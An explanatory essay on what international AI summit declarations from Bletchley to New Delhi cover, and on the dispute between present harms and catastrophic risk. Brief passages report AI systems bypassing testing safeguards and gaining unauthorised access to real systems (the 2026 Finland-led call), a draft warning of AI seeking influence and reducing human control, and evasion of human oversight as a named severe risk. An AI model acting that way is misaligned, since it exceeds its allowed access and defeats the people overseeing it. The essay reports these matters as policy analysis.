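# What international AI summit declarations should cover: present harms, security threats and risks from general-purpose AI

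## What summit declarations are and which risks compete for space in them

Since 2023 governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones have each produced a declaration, which is a statement of shared views and intentions that governments endorse at or around the meeting. Declarations have no legal force. The first came from the summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and in the autumn of 2026 groups of leaders issued two further texts between summits. Most of these documents are only a few pages long, and their drafters have to decide which of AI's many problems to name, in what order, and how strongly.

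### From first draft to signature

States that ratify a treaty are bound by it under international law, usually after their parliaments have agreed. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI when the Bletchley summit met, and Britain and other governments welcomed that work, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A declaration requires much less of a state. New Zealand added its name to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) almost a year after the event, and a signatory that later does the opposite of what it endorsed breaks no law. This is true whether the text is titled a call or a declaration. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for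 AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, and the Dutch government published it a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with the same opening words.

The host government normally writes the first draft. Officials from the countries it hopes will endorse the declaration comment on the draft, and the host revises it until enough of them can accept it. The host's influence tends to show in the text. For example, the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published after the New Delhi summit opens with a Sanskrit maxim about the welfare of all and groups its themes into seven "Chakras", or pillars.

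EU files on the Paris summit of February 2025 show those negotiations from one participant's side. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed the member states' approval before it could sign. In November 2024 it told them that it meant to endorse a statement in the form of a "non-binding instrument", and on 2 December they authorised it to negotiate. It showed national delegations drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, took written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out this sequence. All delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, after two extensions of the procedure, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). The copy circulated the next day, the Council's *Statement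 on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX countries" in place of the number of participants.

A summit declaration needs the agreement of every government that endorses it. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask the host to change it or refuse to endorse the text, so the wording tends towards what the most reluctant country the host wants to keep will accept. The host can also accept fewer endorsements or divide the material between two texts. South Korea and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, chose to have two texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). A day later, a wider group that included ministers from 27 countries agreed the *Seoul Ministerial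 Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024).

### Grades of wording

Much of the dispute about what a declaration covers is about its verbs. Governments can mention an issue, recognise it as a risk, or commit themselves to act on it, and the Bletchley Declaration has an example of each. The signatories mention AI's capacity to produce deceptive content when they "note the potential for unforeseen risks". They recognise risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where they are "especially concerned" about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (those that can do many kinds of task rather than only one). They also commit themselves to act on those frontier risks when they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation.

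Even a commitment can promise little. The Bletchley signatories resolved to cooperate to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act", and each government judges for itself what is appropriate. The Seoul ministers agreed to the more definite task of working together on thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. However, no government undertook to stop a model that crossed a threshold. The New Delhi wording on sharing AI resources is weaker, as the signatories "take note of" a charter and describe it in the same sentence as "voluntary and non-binding".

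These differences explain why a group can object to a declaration that mentions its issue. The Bletchley Declaration names bias, privacy and human rights, and its signatories affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But the programme of joint work near the end of the text covers only frontier AI.

### The issues that compete

Some governments and campaigners want declarations to put present harms first, meaning the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, privacy loss, surveillance, fraud, disinformation and the treatment of workers. Security officials worry more about hostile use, chiefly cyberattacks, weapons development and military AI. Others give priority to risks that grow with the abilities of general-purpose models. These include risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and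 loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Benefits and access also compete for space in declarations, although they are not risks in the ordinary sense. A government whose citizens barely use AI may care most about computing power, skills and affordable internet connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

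The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing governments have to a common scientific reference on AI risk. Its mandate dates from the Bletchley summit, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks here are the effects of widespread deployment on society and the economy, whereas EU law uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The table sets the report's eight risks, and its assessment of the evidence for each, alongside the kinds of issue that compete for space in declarations.

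| Risk | Category in the report | Evidence as of the February 2026 edition | Kind of issue in a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail, fake intimate images | Malicious use | Well documented; little systematic data on how common | Present harm |
| Influence and manipulation | Malicious use | As persuasive as human writing in experiments; real use not yet widespread | Present harm, security threat |
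| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Present harm, security threat, general-purpose AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Several developers could not rule out help to novices | Security threat, general-purpose AI |
| Unreliable output | Malfunction | Invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice | Present harm |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Models lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas | General-purpose AI |
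| Effects on jobs | Systemic | No overall effect on employment; weaker demand for some early-career workers | Present harm, benefits |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking | Present harm |

A drafter could list the same AI-assisted cyberattack as a present harm, a security threat or a risk from general-purpose AI. A hospital that loses its records in such an attack has suffered a present harm. If a foreign state sent the attackers, the attack is also a security threat. It is a risk from general-purpose AI as well, because the danger grows with the models' general abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

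The heading a risk appears under can affect how strongly a declaration addresses it. The Bletchley text places deceptive content among AI's broader social effects, which the signatories merely "note". One paragraph later, it says they are especially concerned that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. Declarations can similarly treat AI's effect on jobs as a harm to workers or as an economic opportunity. The Council of the European Union's copy of the Paris statement lists as a priority AI deployment that "positively shapes the future of work". Advocates of access and advocates of security disagree about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These models help researchers and firms with few resources, but nobody can recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

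An issue can also move from one category to another over time. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, when loss of control looked like a problem for later models. By September 2026, leaders had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which reported that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents do not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, but they make it harder to treat the whole subject as a future risk.

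The report's January 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition omits these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and refers readers to other work on them, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. It also has no separate heading for AGI. Its three categories are therefore a good guide to the risks of advanced models, but they don't cover all the concerns that governments bring to a summit.

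### Why coverage matters when nothing binds

The narrowing of the report is some of the clearest evidence that a declaration's wording has consequences. More than two years after governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, Bengio and colleagues quoted its sentence about the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI to explain their focus. The declaration did not force that choice. They acknowledge that it also mentions fairness and privacy, and they cite extensive consultation and a wish to complement other bodies as well. But an issue that governments had singled out in 2023 was easier to put at the centre of a scientific mandate than one they had listed in passing.

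New institutions draw on declarations in the same way. At the Bletchley summit, Britain announced the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Six months later, leaders at the Seoul summit declared their support for efforts to "create or expand" such institutes, according to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. A ministry that wants money for an institute can cite a statement its own head of government endorsed.

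Declarations also influence the agenda of the next summit, though its host can change it. Participants at Bletchley raised several bolder ideas, such as giving voluntary commitments a legal basis and presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. They agreed to return to these in South Korea and France, according to the UK government's summary. In the Seoul declaration, a copy of which is held by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders looked ahead to the French summit. France then chose five topics of its own: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

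A declaration signals to legislators and companies what governments may regulate next. The Seoul leaders took note of a set of safety commitments by AI companies, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. It is harder to tell how far declarations caused any of this, since companies have their own reasons to look safe. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), he attributes the commitments partly to the companies' interest in public trust, and adds that the commitments did not specify what testing the companies would do or who would see the results.

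### Why space is short

A declaration can mention dozens of issues because adding a noun to a list is easy. Strong wording is rarer because every signatory has to accept it and there is little time to persuade reluctant ones. For Paris, the member states discussed drafts for less than three weeks. For New Delhi, the Commission gave notice in mid-January 2026 that it would join the discussions, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) went to delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. Other governments may have seen drafts earlier.

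Leaders have even less time, since only one of the two days in Paris was for heads of state and government. An official who wants a president to raise a disputed sentence must choose which one. At Bletchley, participants disagreed about which risks should come first but agreed that work on frontier risks need not exclude work on existing harms. Research budgets and ministries can cover both, but this is harder in a short declaration in which governments have to identify the most urgent risks.

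Hosts can avoid negotiating a subject by leaving it out. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so countries did not have to negotiate over military AI. Hosts can also soften the text to attract more signatories. The Paris statement had 61 national signatories soon after the summit, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). The New Delhi declaration reached 90, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, but contained no concrete commitments, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah (2026).

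### Summits and texts, 2023–2026

- **February 2023:** The Netherlands and South Korea co-host a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), separate from the series below.
- **1–2 November 2023:** AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park; 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- **21 May 2024:** AI Seoul Summit; leaders of ten countries and the EU agree the Seoul Declaration.
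- **22 May 2024:** Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agree the Seoul Ministerial Statement.
- **10–11 February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris; 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission sign the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI.
- **February 2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi; 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorse the New Delhi Declaration.
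- **21 September 2026:** Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issue A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- **9 November 2026:** France publishes the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose company signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.
- **Next in the series:** Geneva.

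## Bletchley Park, 2023: catastrophic risk and the objection from present harms

The Bletchley Declaration is about 1,100 words long. Roughly two-fifths of it concerns frontier AI, and about a tenth concerns human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. Campaigners objected to this balance before the declaration came out, because most of the summit objectives Britain had published on 4 September 2023 were about frontier AI.

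### The text in order

The Bletchley Declaration opens with two paragraphs on what AI could do for public services, food security, science, clean energy and the climate. They also note that people already encounter AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice. The declaration then addresses present harms, mostly in one long sentence that lists human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. The signatories only "welcome" international efforts to examine AI's impact and "the recognition" that these matters need attention, and they assign nobody a task. The declaration does not mention job losses, surveillance or AI's energy use.

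The fourth paragraph deals only with frontier AI and is almost twice as long. Its definition also covers narrow systems with harmful capabilities, so a specialised protein-design model could count. The signatories name two sources of danger, which are deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second means that a system does something its developers and users did not want. They say the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. In the paragraph's best-known sentence, they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

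The rest of the declaration is mostly about what to do. The table follows the UK government's published version and gives the approximate word count and strongest undertaking for each passage.

| Passage | Words | Strongest undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, and AI in daily life | 210 | Affirm that AI should be safe, trustworthy and responsible |
| Rights, fairness, bias, privacy, deceptive content | 105 | Affirm that addressing these issues is necessary and urgent |
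| Frontier AI: misuse, control, catastrophic harm | 180 | Affirm that a better understanding of these risks is "especially urgent" |
| International cooperation | 185 | Resolve to cooperate on AI risks in general, and to intensify cooperation on frontier risks |
| Partners and developing countries | 90 | Welcome policies that help developing countries build capacity |
| Developers of frontier AI | 100 | Affirm that they have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
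| Joint agenda and research network | 185 | Resolve to support a research network on frontier AI safety |
| Closing paragraph | 80 | Resolve to sustain a global dialogue and frontier safety research |

One commitment covers present harms. The signatories resolve to work through existing forums on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", which must include bias and privacy, but they set out no programme for that work. For frontier AI, they agree on an agenda to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to have each country develop its own policies, with testing tools, evaluation metrics and government expertise as examples.

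The final wording on frontier AI is milder than Britain's opening position. Sunak, the British prime minister, was pushing other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm", according to Fortune (2023). The published text kept "catastrophic" but softened other phrases. The National (2023) quoted a draft of 16 October stating that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The published text mentions only "unintended issues of control". It also changed the draft's "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities", and "potentially dangerous" systems to "potentially harmful" ones.

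People who worry mainly about human extinction noticed how far the declaration went. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor graded the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The contributor was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that signed.

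### Why Britain kept the scope narrow

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, acknowledged that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. It described AI safety as the prevention of many types of harm, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. That description would cover a wrongly refused loan, but the document limited the summit's main focus to misuse and loss of control.

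Their main reason was that, in their view, existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise these problems. They pointed to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies; the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI); the Council of Europe; the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of large advanced economies; and, within Britain, a government policy paper on AI regulation. They also wanted to keep the discussion focused by limiting it to about 100 participants.

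The summit brought in governments that the older forums had left out. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank, then of the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), lists nine participating countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and GPAI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. This supports Britain's case for a new meeting but weakens the case for leaving present harms to other forums, because those nine countries had no seat in three of them.

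A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) made the political argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and help criminals carry out cyberattacks and fraud. He added that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told his audience not to lose sleep over this, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had to act, because the consequences would be very serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

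Sunak mainly proposed research and testing. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly because he favoured innovation and partly because he doubted that anyone could write good laws for something they did not yet understand. A declaration about shared understanding suited a government with that view.

The scope also shaped the programme. Four roundtables on the first day covered risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control and AI's effects on society. According to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk and were fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. The participants found too little evidence to rule out an existential risk from future models. They also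 said that restrictions on some development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term, but the declaration includes no such measure.

### How the United States and China came to sign

During a visit to Washington in June 2023, Sunak had asked President Joe Biden to back the summit (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). By November the United States was already doing much of what the declaration recommended, so endorsing an agenda of testing and research required little change in US policy. Biden had issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute in London on 1 November. She also said in her speech there, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), that developers would have to submit safety test results to the US government.

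China's presence was more controversial. Sunak defended the invitation by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called it a difficult but correct decision, and argued that Britain could act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing on catastrophic harms. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the Chinese delegation, led by the vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, promoted the country's Global AI Governance Initiative and asked for more representation of developing countries. The declaration's passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity fits that request, although it endorses no Chinese initiative.

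The choice of subjects made agreement easier. Frank observed that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed to cover only non-state attackers, but many people in Washington concerned with AI and cybersecurity were worried about China itself, especially the theft of AI companies' secrets. An argument over that could have ended the cooperation. Frank thought consensus on biological weapons should be much easier, since the countries present could build on an existing treaty against them. According to the UK government's summary as chair, military AI was not a main subject on either day.

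Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, drew a less flattering conclusion, suggesting that "nebulous long-term risks" might unite countries more readily than "fractious, seemingly intractable challenges" such as disinformation and threats to democracy. This is plausible because rules on surveillance or political speech concern how a government treats its own citizens, and the United States and China would have struggled to agree on them. The declaration twice allows for different approaches according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left each government free to act at home much as before.

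### The objection: attention for actual victims

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. It contains several complaints that need separate answers.

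The signatories' first objection was that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks while people were already suffering harm. They wrote of workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers treated unfairly because of their identity or postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

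At the US embassy two days later, Harris argued for a definition of safety that covers the "full spectrum of AI risk". She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and required global action. Then she described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images, and about a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She did not claim that one kind of risk distracted from the other.

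Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said outright in an April 2024 interview with the newspaper El País that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes that interview alongside similar statements by other researchers.

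*What Is AI Safety? (2025)* describes how a narrow definition of "AI safety" could draw attention away from present harms. If the term meant only the prevention of catastrophes from future systems, projects on present harms would automatically fall down the list of research priorities, and experts on those harms would have no place in political debate about safety. This could happen even if nobody thought discrimination was unimportant, because officials would have classified it as a separate issue. Britain's summit partly resembled this scenario, since three of the four risk roundtables excluded most present harms by design. But participants in the fourth, chaired by the technology policy expert Marietje Schaake, called AI's effects on democracy, rights and fairness an "existential threat" to them.

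Critics had different present harms in mind. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee listed cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term dangers. These are closer to Britain's misuse category than to the open letter's algorithmic firings. The paper argues that neither side of the dispute adequately describes harm to poorer countries, and cites misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

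### Whom talk of catastrophe serves

The open letter's second complaint was about power. Its signatories said the companies building frontier systems "now seek to shape the rules". Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, raised this concern in person at the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned government leaders and company executives about further entrenching a few companies that had already accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital.

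Critics have proposed several ways in which talk of catastrophic risk might help such companies. It could attract investors by suggesting that the products are powerful enough to end the world. Warnings about future models could distract regulators from the models already on sale. And if the danger is highly technical, governments could turn for advice to the engineers who build the systems.

Depending on its definition, the word "frontier" can exclude AI systems already in use. In July 2023, four leading developers launched an industry body and defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Under that definition, no model already on the market counts as a frontier model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called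 "frontier" a "moving-target term" that excluded existing models from governance. The governments at Bletchley used a broader definition. It covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it includes the best systems already in use, but it still leaves out the simpler software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the other mechanisms. They attribute the rise in AI investment to the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused it. Technology executives were already influential because of their wealth, they argue. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the harm their products did, and that a company that warns of extinction risks stricter regulation if legislators believe it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns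 on existential risk, so he too has a stake in the dispute. The historical comparison is also incomplete, because a company can welcome alarm about future products if it expects the resulting rules to be voluntary, and Sunak had just said he would not rush to regulate.

AI companies disagreed about how much to emphasise catastrophic risk. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, complained about "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowding out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the summit's emphasis on existential risk. Meta had an interest in making this argument because it had published the trained parameters of its Llama 2 model, and Frank thought the scepticism about open models at Bletchley was aimed almost entirely at that model. Strict rules for frontier AI might suit a developer that keeps its best model private and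 harm one that gives its model away. The claim that talk of catastrophic risk serves "Big Tech" therefore fits some large companies much better than others.

The evidence that companies influenced the summit itself is stronger. Seven frontier developers published safety policies for it, and company leaders joined the second day's talks and agreed to a plan for testing their next models. Hall and Ray accepted that no rules would work without the industry's cooperation, but they thought its influence had pushed the agenda towards catastrophic risks. Whether the companies benefited does not affect whether those risks are real.

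### Who was in the room

The third complaint was about who took part, and it would have applied even if the summit had been about discrimination. The letter's signatories said that the workers and communities most affected by AI "have been marginalised by the Summit", and they called its involvement of civil society "selective and limited". Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping AI's future.

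Britain held a roundtable with civil-society groups and partnered on four public events before the summit, and about 150 representatives attended the summit itself, including Kak and others from outside government and industry. But most of the civil-society organisations that came to London for the summit had not been invited, so they met separately at the British Library. Hall and Ray found that participants from outside government had learned of their invitations a month or less in advance. British visas took three weeks on average and travel money was scarce, which put researchers from poorer countries at a disadvantage. Governments from the global South did take part, including those of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

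Britain's case for a small meeting explains why some people had to be left out, but not why companies got places and trade unions did not. Drafters can also name an affected group in a declaration without hearing from it, and those who wrote the sentence about fairness and privacy had little help from people who had experienced unfair decisions.

### Replies to the objection

Sunak replied that governments should prepare for a sufficiently bad outcome even when it is improbable. A 1% chance of harming ten million people has the same expected toll as certain harm to 100,000. Governments also need to prepare in advance because some harms can't be undone. A court can free and compensate a wrongly convicted man, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

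Many scientists are unwilling to do this arithmetic with numbers that nobody can measure. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public arena handles risk, responds to them. Bletchley offers limited support to each side. Its participants could not put a probability on loss of control, and the declaration does not give one. But the case for studying misuse did not depend on a distant future, because participants in the first roundtable concluded that existing models already made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people. Present harms can also be irreversible, as when someone spends years in prison because of a false facial match.

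A second reply is that other institutions already address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to a climate conference, which concentrates on global warming although habitat loss and air pollution matter too. Countries can regulate hiring software at home, whereas a model released in one country can help an attacker in another. This is a good reason to give a two-day meeting a narrow subject, but a poor answer to a citizen whose government has no effective domestic process. Britain told critics that it was handling societal harms through its own policy work, while its prime minister was saying he would not rush to regulate.

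The third reply is that the two sets of risks need many of the same tools. Developers must test a model to find out whether it discriminates or can help make a weapon. Sunak gave Britain's new institute a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". Harris announced a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Participants in the roundtable on society asked governments to clarify how existing law on liability, privacy and intellectual property applied to AI. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent large accidents as well as small ones. The open letter's signatories similarly wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

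*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's existing effects on politics and society could worsen other existential risks, even without a superintelligent machine. For instance, a society that cannot agree on basic facts may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. On this view, even a declaration concerned only with catastrophic risk should cover disinformation.

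Measures against present harms and measures against catastrophic risk overlap only in part. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens will not reveal that a bank's software rejects applicants from certain postcodes, and that software may be so simple that no frontier institute would examine it. Governments that build only tools for testing frontier models will miss much of what the letter's signatories described.

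### Evidence on distraction

The claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms can be tested, at least among the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States in February 2024. The second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain in May, and the third had 4,800 in the United States in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each study.

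One group of participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short lead text. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in content but not in style. In the first study, participants rated how capable AI is of causing different kinds of outcome. The second study instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions.

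As intended, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, they should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table gives these differences, with p-values in brackets corrected for the large number of comparisons. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

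| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, scale 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, scale 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, scale 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven differences suggests that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed significance after correction. The third study did not reproduce it, but that study had no British participants, so it cannot exclude an effect in Britain. In the one clearly significant result, existential headlines raised concern about immediate harms. Across all groups in the third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate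 harms than existential ones.

These experiments are good, but they address a narrower question than the one the critics raised. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. The ratings in the table also let people express more concern about everything, but a minister with one meeting or an official with one paragraph has to leave something out. The participants were members of the public, so their answers do not show how diplomats choose priorities. Hoes herself was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the finding as a refutation of the distraction claim, which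 the evidence does not support. A review from September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but regards its bearing on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

Later research has addressed related questions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that communication centred on extinction has not produced lasting public engagement. Several of the authors work for advocacy or campaigning organisations, and the study tested what persuades people, not whether one worry displaces another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* surveyed 272 experts, who each chose three main concerns for 2025–2030 from 24 risks. The top three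 were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen sides between present harm and catastrophe, their answers would probably have favoured one kind of risk more heavily.

The evidence about governments is only indirect. Swoboda and colleagues note that Biden's executive order, issued the same week as the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. California's governor later signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. At Harris's request, ten foundations had committed $200 million to work such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. These examples suggest that a government can pay attention to both kinds of risk, but they come from American domestic politics, where there are many more laws to pass and budgets to spend than at a summit.

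The summits' own record is less reassuring about present harms. Bletchley's joint agenda left them out, and the International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition. The stated reason in both cases was that other bodies were doing that work. Neither decision shows that those bodies lost money, staff or a minister's time as a result, which is the evidence needed to support the distraction argument.

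## Seoul, 2024: naming severe risks and adding innovation and inclusion

The AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024 was smaller than the Bletchley Park meeting, and its leaders met by video. Leaders, ministers and companies each issued a text. In theirs, the leaders added innovation and inclusivity to the subject of safety, and the ministers identified particular dangers more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had.

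### Who endorsed what

| Text | Endorsed by | Severe risks named | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | None; each company chooses | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risks |

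The leaders came from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The ministers' group also included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. All but three of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration endorsed the ministers' statement, the exceptions being Brazil, China and Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, also endorsed the ministers' statement.

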